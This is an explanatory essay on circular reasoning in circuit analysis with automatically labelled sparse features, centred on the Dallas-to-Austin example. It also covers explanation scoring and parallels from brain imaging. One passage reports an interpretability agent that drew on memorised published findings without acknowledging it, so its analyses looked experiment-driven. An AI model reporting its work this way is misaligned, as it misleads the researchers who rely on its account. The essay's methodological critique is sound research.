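# Circular reasoning in circuit analysis that relies on automated feature labels

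## How do features get labels, and how do labelled features become a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Within this field, circuit analysis looks for circuits, which are sets of components inside a network that together produce a particular behaviour. In language models, these components are often features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that a second network has learned to pick out. A single model can yield millions of features, all of which start out unlabelled. A person or another language model writes a short label for each, and researchers then read the labelled features as the steps of a computation. Their reasoning risks becoming circular when they also use those labels, which were written to make the circuit readable, as evidence for what its steps are.

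Much of the work in this area uses the same example. Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a capable model answers "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, as a person probably would, or it might have memorised a direct link between the two cities. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does both in parallel. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) found a similar intermediate step in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google.

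### From activations to features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token position. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with units called neurons.

Labelling each neuron by what it responds to mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) adopts the usual explanation, superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

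A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo the spreading. It takes an activation and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If h is the original activation, the rebuilt version is

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b

Each d is the direction that belongs to one feature, each z is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a fixed offset. If only two features are active at the token "Dallas", at strengths 6 and 2, the rebuilt activation is six times the first direction plus twice the second, plus the offset. The network computes the strengths from h by multiplying it by a learned matrix, adding another offset and passing the result through a function that never returns a negative number. According to Hanna and colleagues, the dictionary often has at least 32 times as many entries as h has numbers. Training pushes the network to make ĥ close to h while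 keeping almost all the strengths at zero. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary and how hard to push for sparsity, but the training algorithm finds the directions without anyone specifying beforehand what the features should be about.

A transcoder uses the same equations as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It can therefore replace part of the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes the activations at one point. This makes it possible to trace influence from one feature to another. Anthropic's 2025 work used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction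 error was about 22 per cent, so its features miss a fair amount of the model's activity.

### From features to labels

To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run the model over a large collection of text and record the feature's activation at every token. The excerpts where the feature is most strongly active, called top-activating examples, are the usual evidence for a label. Another source of evidence is the list of output tokens that the feature most directly promotes or suppresses.

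Labelling is the first step that involves interpretation. In the original Anthropic studies, researchers read the excerpts and wrote the labels. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically written labels but generally found human ones more reliable. But a person can label only a small fraction of a dictionary with millions of features, so it has become standard to have a language model, called the explainer, write the labels from the excerpts.

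Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) print their whole procedure in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, which makes it a convenient example. Their explainer is GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. For each feature, it receives five excerpts with the most relevant tokens marked, and lists of the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. It also receives the prompt under study, with an instruction to use it "only for disambiguation, not as proof by itself". It must return a label of one to five words and a few words of elaboration.

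The instructions also describe three kinds of feature. Some respond to a token or a family of tokens, and the label should name it. Others push the model towards a particular next word, and their labels take the form "say X". The explainer has to use the excerpts to distinguish these two kinds. If the marked tokens are content words, it should treat the feature as representing the concept. If they are small structural words such as "in" or "the", and the same sort of thing keeps coming right after them, it may use "say X". The remaining features are more abstract, and the explainer should describe the kind of context they appear in.

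On the Dallas prompt this produced labels such as these:

| Label | What the explainer added, in brief |
|---|---|
| Texas (state) | active on mentions of Texas and its cities and counties; promotes "Texas", "TX", "Texan" |
| Dallas (city) | active on Dallas and nearby local names, such as the *Dallas Morning News* |
| say capital city | active on prepositions and articles before place names; promotes "Washington", "Beijing", "Canberra" |
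| capital (economics) | active on "capital" in the financial sense |
| say "governor" | active on state names and state officials; promotes "governor" |

All five features, including the financial one, were active on a question about geography. Researchers can also score a label by asking another language model to predict where the feature will be active based on the label.

### From features to a graph

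Each label describes one feature. To see how features affect each other, researchers build an attribution graph, which covers a single prompt and a single next token. Anthropic published the method in March 2025. An open-source version by Hanna and colleagues, circuit-tracer, followed two months later, along with a web interface on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), anyone can use these tools to generate and annotate graphs for supported open models, and to change feature values to see how the output changes.

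The construction starts by putting the transcoder's features in place of the model's MLP layers. Because the features do not rebuild the activations perfectly, the algorithm adds "error nodes" that make up the difference. It also freezes the attention patterns, and some scaling factors, at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. After these adjustments the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

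edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is how much one unit of s raises the input to t, with everything frozen as described. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the most likely outputs. It doesn't show why attention moved information from one position to another, because the attention patterns are fixed from the start.

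Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute size of every edge and rescales the edges so that those arriving at each node sum to one. If A is the resulting table of edges, then

B = A + A² + A³ + …

adds up the strength of every path between any two nodes, however many intermediate stops it has. From B the algorithm reads off each node's total influence on the output, ranks the nodes, and by default keeps the top ones that together account for roughly 80 per cent of it. It then prunes the edges among the survivors in a similar way.

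The ranking is mechanical, but people choose the cut-off. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. The threshold greatly affects the graph's size. On one of their prompts, about completing an acronym, a threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes, the default of 0.8 left 55, and 0.7 left 27. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used a graph of 1,182 features, while Patel and colleagues, who used different transcoders and a threshold of 0.4, had 42.

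### From a graph to "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin"

A pruned graph is still hard to read. Many of its features seem to do nearly the same job, so researchers group them into supernodes, which they treat as single units. In the Haiku study, people did this by hand, and it took a lot of judgement.

The "Texas" supernode holds several features that respond to different Texas-related things, such as text about the state's law and government. Lindsey and colleagues grouped them because their main function on this prompt appeared to be representing Texas in general. They assigned a feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas to the "say Austin" supernode instead, because it most strongly promotes the token "Austin". The "capital" supernode combines features for the exact word "capital" with others that respond to the idea in several languages. The "say a capital" supernode includes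 a feature whose promoted tokens look unrelated to one another, but which is often active just before the name of a country's capital.

Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by looking at each feature's text excerpts, the tokens it promotes, and its connections in the graph, giving more weight to one or another depending on the case. They describe the process as "inherently somewhat subjective". They also tried automatic clustering, but no method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

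Once the groups exist, software combines the edges between their members, and the researchers draw arrows where the totals are large. In the Haiku graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from features for "state". In parallel, "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin". "Dallas" also has a direct edge to "say Austin". The familiar summary, "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin", describes one route through this diagram. In that summary, each supernode on the route is a stage, a step that the circuit supposedly carries out. At the middle stage, the model supposedly recalls which state contains Dallas.

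The Gemma-2-2B version is smaller. People picked 21 features and sorted most of them into five supernodes: "capital", "state", "Texas", "preposition followed by place name" and "capital cities / say a capital city". Dallas has no supernode and appears only as a prompt token. By Birardi and Paulo's count, about 30 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through this annotated part.

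Because a graph describes the substitute rather than the original model, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses, which they test on the original. They settled their labels and groups before measuring any effects. Their best-known experiment used steering, which means raising or lowering features' activations to see how the behaviour changes. They took the features they had labelled "California" from a matching prompt about Oakland, switched them on in the Dallas prompt, and pushed the "Texas" features below zero. Haiku then answered "Sacramento" with 97 per cent probability. Hanna and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Gemma-2-2B with larger adjustments, and "Sacramento" again replaced "Austin" as the most likely answer.

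### The cost of doing it by hand

Patel and colleagues give one to two researcher-hours as the time needed to fully annotate one graph. They cite Lindsey and colleagues, who wrote that the overall picture is usually clear within that time and that validation can take longer. That is manageable for a case study, but not for a large collection of graphs. According to a 2025 overview of circuit research by several laboratories, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, people had already generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Annotating all of those by hand would take one person years of full-time work. This is why there is interest in using a language model to group features as well as label them, which Patel and colleagues do for about five cents per heavily pruned graph.

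### What the graph measures and what the labels add

Software computes the activations and the edges without using any labels. The activations record how strongly each feature responded to the prompt. The edges are estimates of how much each feature contributed to the others and to the output, under the frozen conditions described above. Pruning uses these same numbers.

In the annotated Gemma-2-2B graph, the "Texas" supernode includes feature 15589 in layer 20 and feature 2268 in layer 14. If someone deleted every label, these features would still be active at the token "Dallas" and have an estimated influence on the answer "Austin". A reader could still see that they lie between the city and the answer, but would need the labels to conclude that they represent Texas and that the model is therefore recalling a state.

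## Where does the reasoning become circular?

To say that a group of features "is the stage that recalls the state" is to make three claims at once, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others. For the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt, the claims are:

- Activity: the features are active when a text concerns Texas.
- Effect: the features change later computation as information about Texas would. Making them stronger should favour "Austin", for instance, and should not favour "Sacramento".
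- Role: later features depend on them because they carry the identity of the state, which the model then uses to find the capital.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, with examples from both brains and models. Researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Silencing a brain region can also have an effect even if the region doesn't play the expected role. When researchers briefly silence one region in a zebra finch, its song breaks down at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so the loss of song doesn't show what the region itself does.

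Similarly, a feature that is active on text about Texas might make the model more likely to output "Austin" only because the two words often appear in the same articles. On the Dallas prompt, this feature would pass tests of both activity and effect, even though the model never used the state to look up a capital. It would probably push towards "Austin" about as strongly if the prompt asked for the state's largest city.

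A label written from activating text is direct evidence only for the activity claim. If the explainer also saw the tokens that the feature promotes, the label may be evidence about the feature's direct effect on the output, but not about its effect on later features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rate a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence even for a description of the feature.

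The edges of an attribution graph bear on features' effects, but the feature labels come from evidence about when the features are active. A reader who sees an arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" will naturally take it to mean that the model used the state to find the capital. That reading assumes the labels also describe the features' roles in the computation.

### Four circles

An argument is circular when it assumes its conclusion. Circuit analysis seldom does this outright. More often, a check on a label relies on whatever produced the label, so the check is likely to succeed even if the label is wrong. This can happen in at least four ways.

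The simplest way for the reasoning to become circular is to use the same examples to write a label and to check it. Patel and colleagues print some of their labels next to comments by a person who looked at each feature's excerpts and promoted tokens. For "Texas (state)", the person comments that all the excerpts discuss Texas locations, so the description is faithful. But the explainer wrote the label from the same kind of evidence. A comparison like this would catch an explainer that had misread its excerpts. It wouldn't show, say, that the feature is also active, a little less strongly, on text about Oklahoma, because such text wouldn't be among the top few excerpts. The usual scoring methods are better in this respect because, as McCann (2026) notes in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, they check whether a label predicts the feature's activity on held-out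 text.

An annotator's prior knowledge can also make the reasoning circular. Anyone familiar with American geography can fill in the step between Dallas and Austin without looking inside a model. Patel and colleagues give the language model that groups their features both the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens. They instruct it to take group names from the members' labels and not from the prompt, but also to drop any group with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning chain. Following the second instruction requires some prior idea of what that chain should be.

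Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that a language model can already know the published findings it is being tested on. They built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component of a known circuit does. The components were mostly attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, rather than sparse features. The agent could design and run experiments, and OpenAI's GPT-5 compared its conclusions with those of human researchers. The agent did fairly well across six published circuit analyses. One of them concerned a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When asked about this circuit without running any experiments, Claude listed attention heads by number along with their published roles.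 On another task, it didn't acknowledge knowing the published findings but could still guess an algorithm close to the one in the literature.

The agent did use its experimental results, though. Haklay and colleagues blended the results with randomly shuffled versions of them, and accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled share went above 70 per cent. Below that it hardly changed, which could mean either that Claude was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise. Readers of the agent's output would have had little warning of the problem, because Claude never mentioned recognising the circuit during the analysis and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. The Dallas prompt could easily have the same problem, since the "Texas" supernode may be in newer annotators' training data.

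An annotator that chooses its own tests may choose ones that are likely to confirm what it expects. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a puzzle from human psychology, in which the solver proposes triples of numbers, is told whether each one fits a hidden rule, and tries to work out the rule. The models often proposed triples that would confirm their current guess rather than ones that might refute it. Prompts designed to counter this habit raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent.

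Grouping features by their labels can also make the reasoning circular. A language model may group features because their labels are similar, and a judge may then check the group by picking out a member from a list of labels, as in one of the two tests that Patel and colleagues use. A high score shows that the labels in the group are similar, but that is why the features were grouped in the first place. The score could be just as high if all the labels were wrong in the same way. Their other test uses text excerpts instead of feature labels, so it is tied to the features' activations but not to their effects. Another option is to group features by their measured connections and describe the groups afterwards, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *ADAG*.

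Finally, one language model, or several similar ones, may perform every step. In the study by Patel and colleagues, GPT-5 mini wrote the labels, formed the groups and served as the main judge. If it tends to read "Texas" into a mixed list of southern place names, it may do so at every step, and the agreement between the steps will look like confirmation. The ranking of the methods stayed roughly the same with two other judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, so a quirk of GPT-5 mini as a judge probably doesn't explain the scores. This is weaker evidence against errors that models from different companies share. Haklay and colleagues used an agent from Anthropic and a judge from OpenAI, and both showed signs of recalling the published circuit.

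### How much does it mean to find the expected stage?

The damage from this circular reasoning depends on how often an annotator reports a stage that isn't there. As an invented example, suppose an annotator reports a "Texas" stage in 95 per cent of graphs that have one and in 60 per cent of graphs that don't. The false-alarm rate could be that high because features for Texan topics may well be active at the word "Dallas" even if the model goes straight from Dallas to Austin. The annotator would see those features' labels and would already be expecting a stage.

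Take 200 graphs, half of which have a real stage. The annotator reports one in 95 of the graphs that have it and in 60 of the graphs that don't. That makes 155 reports, of which 95 are right, or 61 per cent. Without looking at any reports, one would have said 50 per cent. In general, by Bayes' theorem,

odds after a report = odds before × (0.95 / 0.60) ≈ odds before × 1.58

The table gives the result for three starting points. The last column shows the result if the same annotator had a false-alarm rate of only 5 per cent.

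| Chance of a real stage beforehand | After a report | After no report | After a report, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 3% | 83% |
| 50% | 61% | 11% | 95% |
| 80% | 86% | 33% | 99% |

With the high false-alarm rate, the annotator is more informative when it finds nothing than when it reports a stage. A sceptic who starts out 20 per cent confident has hardly any reason to revise that estimate after a report. With the low rate, the same report should change the sceptic's mind, even though the annotator is no better at spotting real stages.

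Measuring false alarms requires graphs known to lack the stage, and these are scarce. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that each call for an intermediate state or country, and their pipeline found the expected one in 97. They inspected the other three by hand and concluded that only one graph had no features for the intermediate step. One graph is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. That graph also counts as a negative only in terms of activity, because it had no features with the right subject matter. A graph could have many Texas features and still lack the stage in the sense of the role claim.

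Running the annotator again on the same labels, with the same prompt and answer in view, adds less evidence than an independent report would, because the runs would tend to repeat the same mistake. Five reports that each multiply the odds by 1.58 would together raise an even chance to about 91 per cent only if they were independent.

### Two errors from brain imaging

Functional MRI records activity in about 100,000 small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, and researchers often select a subset to study. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against using the same data both to choose the voxels and to test a hypothesis about them, which they call double dipping. In one demonstration, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels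 using all the data before dividing the data into one half for training a classifier and another for testing it. The classifier seemed able to identify both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with accuracies above 90 per cent, but it did equally well on random numbers.

After Kriegeskorte and colleagues corrected the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance (50 per cent). On the real data, accuracy for the kind of judgement also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75 per cent and remained significant. The circular analysis had exaggerated the one real effect and gave no way to distinguish it from the false one. Of 134 functional MRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think that all 57 were wrong in their main claims.

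Circular analysis continued in neuroscience after the warning. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) estimated that circular reasoning had affected more than three thousand studies in the field over the previous decade. Some of those analyses presented existing knowledge as new discovery. An annotator makes a similar mistake when it uses its prior knowledge that Dallas is in Texas to find a "Texas" stage.

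Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described a different error, known as reverse inference. Researchers know from earlier studies that a brain region is active during some mental process, so when they see the region active in a new task, they conclude that the process took place. This doesn't follow, because other processes may activate the same region. One of Poldrack's examples is a study of rats that found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, during suckling than after a dose of cocaine. The researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". The corresponding argument about labelled features would be that text about Texas activates a feature, the feature is active at "Dallas", and so the model is recalling Texas.

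Poldrack also calculated the strength of such an inference in one case. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, 19 per cent of those involving language activated a part of Broca's area, a region traditionally linked to language, as did about 8.5 per cent of the others. Activity there multiplies the odds that language is involved by about 2.3, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 69 per cent. By a common convention, this is weak evidence. Activity in smaller regions was stronger evidence, with a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide.

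Sparse features may well be more selective than a patch of cortex, since researchers impose sparsity in the hope of getting features that respond to only a few things. They are also much easier to study. Part of the harm in double dipping comes from noise in the measurements, but a model's activations on a given prompt are essentially the same every time. New text is easy to get, so researchers can check a feature's selectivity on as much of it as they like. They can also set the feature to any value and rerun the same prompt, which nobody can do with a voxel.

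Interpretability researchers can also run controls that neuroscientists can't, such as repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and a standard analysis reported brain activity related to the emotions in the pictures. The paper lists several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, that can produce plausible explanations even for random networks. Such controls are easy to run, so interpretability researchers have less excuse for omitting them than brain-imaging researchers would.

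Automated annotation carries a risk that voxel-selection software does not, because a language model can fill gaps with its knowledge of the world. If it is shown "Dallas" and "Austin", it can supply "Texas" as the step between them.

### When is the circularity harmless?

Many researchers would reply that this is ordinary science. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering a network as breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing them. If a hypothesis fails, researchers improve either the hypothesis or the way they divided up the network. Patel and colleagues call circuit tracing a tool for generating hypotheses, and Lindsey and colleagues took the same view of their graphs. Poldrack also thought reverse inference useful for suggesting ideas to test in later experiments.

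This defence seems right up to a point. The idea of a "Texas" stage can come from labels or from an atlas, provided that a proper test follows. Revising a label after seeing new excerpts isn't circular either, because the new excerpts might have fitted the old label badly. The defence fails when someone counts the stages that an annotator reported and treats the count as a finding about the model, with no further test.

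Circularity is harmful only when the later test could not have contradicted the label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of tests that did contradict one. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all. Texts written to fit a narrower label, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit that label also failed to activate it. Its actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

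A test can be capable of failing and still not test the label. When Patel and colleagues switched off the groups for the intermediate state or country, the probability of the correct answer fell, and when they doubled the groups' activations, it rose. The results could have been different, so they are good evidence that the groups matter. But they would have been the same whatever the groups were labeled. Testing a label requires a prediction that a different label would not have given. Lindsey and colleagues had such a prediction when they replaced the "Texas" features with their "California" ones. If the "California" features had stood only for the American West in general, there would have been little reason to expect "Sacramento" rather than Phoenix or Salt Lake City.

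## What does a high explanation score show?

An explanation score measures how well a judge can predict when a feature is active from its label alone. It is therefore evidence about the feature's activity, not its effect or role. Even for activity, a high score is weaker evidence than it looks. An early test of some of the highest-scoring labels found that they missed about half of what activated the neurons they described. Features taken from models with random weights can also score well.

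### Simulation scoring

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI devised the scoring method that most later ones build on. They labelled the individual neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Other researchers have since applied the method to sparse features.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, go through the procedure. The researchers ran 50,000 excerpts through GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 labelled each neuron from the 20 that activated it most. GPT-4 then also served as the simulator. It received the label and some text for evaluation, but not the neuron's real activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

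r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulator's prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score of 0 means that the two have no linear relation.

In an invented example, a feature is active on mentions of Texas and its cities. Two simulators read the same eight tokens, one with the label "Texas (state)" and the other with the label "American place names".

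| | She | moved | from | Dallas | to | Austin | , | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "Texas (state)" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "American place names" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

For the first label, both averages are 2.5. The numerator is 98 and each of the two sums of squares is 102, so the score is 98/102, or 0.96. The same calculation gives the second label 0.90. That label is far too broad, but it still scores well because every place in this sentence is in Texas. If Denver replaces Dallas, the real activation at the fourth token drops to 0. "Texas (state)" then scores 0.98 and "American place names" scores only 0.67. So a broad label's score depends heavily on whether the test text includes words that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

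Bills and colleagues also defined a causal version of the score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed. For comparison, they replaced the activations with the neuron's average:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output using the predictions / change in output using the average)

An ablation score of 1 would mean that replacing the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones doesn't change the model's output. This score took a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. The ablation score tests whether the predicted activations are accurate enough to keep the model working, so a label could score well by describing the neuron's inputs without mentioning how the neuron affects the output.

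Most of the labels scored poorly. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but these were less than 1 per cent of the total. When OpenAI announced the work, it warned that even a high-scoring label describes only a correlation and might do very badly on unfamiliar text. As an example of what the labels leave out, it said that a neuron active on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or might be counting sentences.

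Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that the simulator is another opaque language model. It is therefore hard to know whether a high score comes from a good label or from a simulator that is good at guessing patterns.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires predicting an activation value for every token, which is slow and needs a capable model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with simpler yes-or-no questions. They argued that because a sparse feature is inactive on almost all text, a good label should above all separate the text that activates the feature from the text that doesn't.

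In detection, the judge reads the label and several excerpts, and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In one of their examples, the label is about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The judge should pick an excerpt about the Patriots' tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The judge doesn't need to identify which word in the excerpt activates the feature.

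In fuzzing, each excerpt has some words highlighted, and the judge decides whether those words activate the feature. With the same label, the judge should accept an excerpt with "running backs" highlighted but reject one about offensive line coaches if the highlighted word is "about", even though the topic is right. A label that names the right word but omits the required context can therefore do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the word is common.

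Both methods can catch labels that are too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" covers everything that activates the feature, so it has high recall, but it has low precision because it also covers a lot of text that doesn't. The label "*stop* after *don't*" has high precision but lower recall, since it misses "stop" after "won't".

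In practice, the tests are much better at catching labels that are too narrow than labels that are too broad. Testers often use equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts, and pick the non-activating ones at random. If a judge classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly, the label scores 90 per cent. But if the feature is active in one excerpt out of 10,000, a million ordinary excerpts contain 100 that activate it. The judge would find 90 of those and wrongly pick 99,990 others. A label can therefore score 90 per cent while appearing to cover about a thousand times as much text as the feature responds to.

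Other researchers have found the same weakness. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), scoring depends disproportionately on recall, so broad labels score well even when they are inaccurate. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and Yan (2025) tested common evaluation metrics with two simple sanity checks. Many failed, giving the same score after massive changes to the labels.

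### A test of the highest-scoring labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked the GPT-4 labels that looked most trustworthy. It sampled 300 of the labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6 per cent of the neurons reached.

The researchers first tested whether each label correctly predicted when its neuron was active. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron was active on it. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found that over 95 per cent were valid.

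On average, the neurons were active on 64 per cent of the phrases that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50 per cent of the phrases that activated the neurons. The labels contained real information, since labels paired with random neurons got almost nothing right. But within this group, a higher simulation score didn't go with greater accuracy (the correlation was −0.1). Every label in the group had scored at least 0.8, which left little room for a strong correlation, but a reader still couldn't have used the scores to find the more accurate labels.

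One neuron had the label "days of the week". It was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". Its activity seems to have depended as much on the preposition as on the day. Another neuron, labelled as responding to small or minor changes, was about equally active on "drastic", "major" and "enormous".

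Huang and colleagues show how such labels can score so well. Imagine a neuron that is active on "2000" but not on "2001", with a label that says it responds to both. Bills and colleagues computed the score from ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. The high-activation excerpts contain only "2000", so the mistake can show up only if "2001" appears in one of the random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is

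1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5 per cent

The label can get a perfect score the other 99.5 per cent of the time, even though it is wrong for half of what it covers.

The second part of the study tested whether neurons with a relevant label causally affect the model's answers. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a group of neurons carries the year the model uses to answer, then giving those neurons the values they have for the year 2000 should make the model answer "2001". The researchers built similar tasks for several concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, using only prompts that the model already completed correctly. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had given them a relevant label, and swapped the values of between the top 1 per cent and all of the neurons in a layer.

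On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the relevant labels had about as much effect as swapping the same number of random neurons. The labels about numbers did somewhat better than chance. Both methods worked much less well than ignoring the labels and picking the neurons whose measured activity best separated the relevant words from the others in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons chosen by activity accounted for about 80 per cent of the causal effect.

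That last comparison somewhat favored the direct measurements, because they came from the test prompts and the labels didn't. Still, it suggests that activity can help find neurons that matter causally, and that GPT-4 lost much of this information when it turned the activity into labels and scores.

These results are about single neurons, which Huang and colleagues doubted were the right unit to study. They did not find a single neuron in any task that could change the model's answer by itself. Labels for sparse features may have different error rates.

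Explainers have also improved. OpenAI had already found that more capable explainers wrote higher-scoring labels, though Atkinson and Feucht say the gains were slow. The explainer in *SAEExplainer*, which found the narrower and better label about the Dart programming language, learned from feedback about what activates a feature. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concluded that choices in setting up a labelling pipeline account for most of the variation in scores. A new explainer's higher score may therefore be due in large part to how the researchers ran the comparison.

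### An audit of newer labels

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked labels that a stronger explainer had written for sparse features instead of neurons. They used Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library for labelling and scoring features, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as both explainer and judge. They then compared the labels of the first 50 features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B with labels written by a person.

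By their standards, 19 of the 50 labels failed:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the text that activates a feature when its effect on the next word would have been the better description.
- Two were factually wrong. One of these described "short substrings" when the feature was active on tokens ending in the letter u.
- Three were unclear or far too long. One took 89 words to list days and times, where 14 words would have done.

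This is a demanding standard. Only two labels were simply false. The three unclear ones are a problem of style, which leaves 16 labels, about a third, with something wrong in their content. In circuit analysis, the seven that missed the feature's effect on the next word may be the most serious, because a reader could place the feature near the input when it belongs near the output.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to do better. It could write test sentences, compare strong and weak activations, steer the model and revise its label. They also asked interpretability researchers to write labels with similar tools. For 27 features, they had scores for all three sources:

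| Source of the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

To compute the embedding score, a small model turns the label and the excerpts into lists of numbers. The score depends on whether the label's list is closer to those of activating excerpts than to those of other excerpts, so no judge has to apply the label.

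The human experts did best on only one of 27 features. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than human-written ones.

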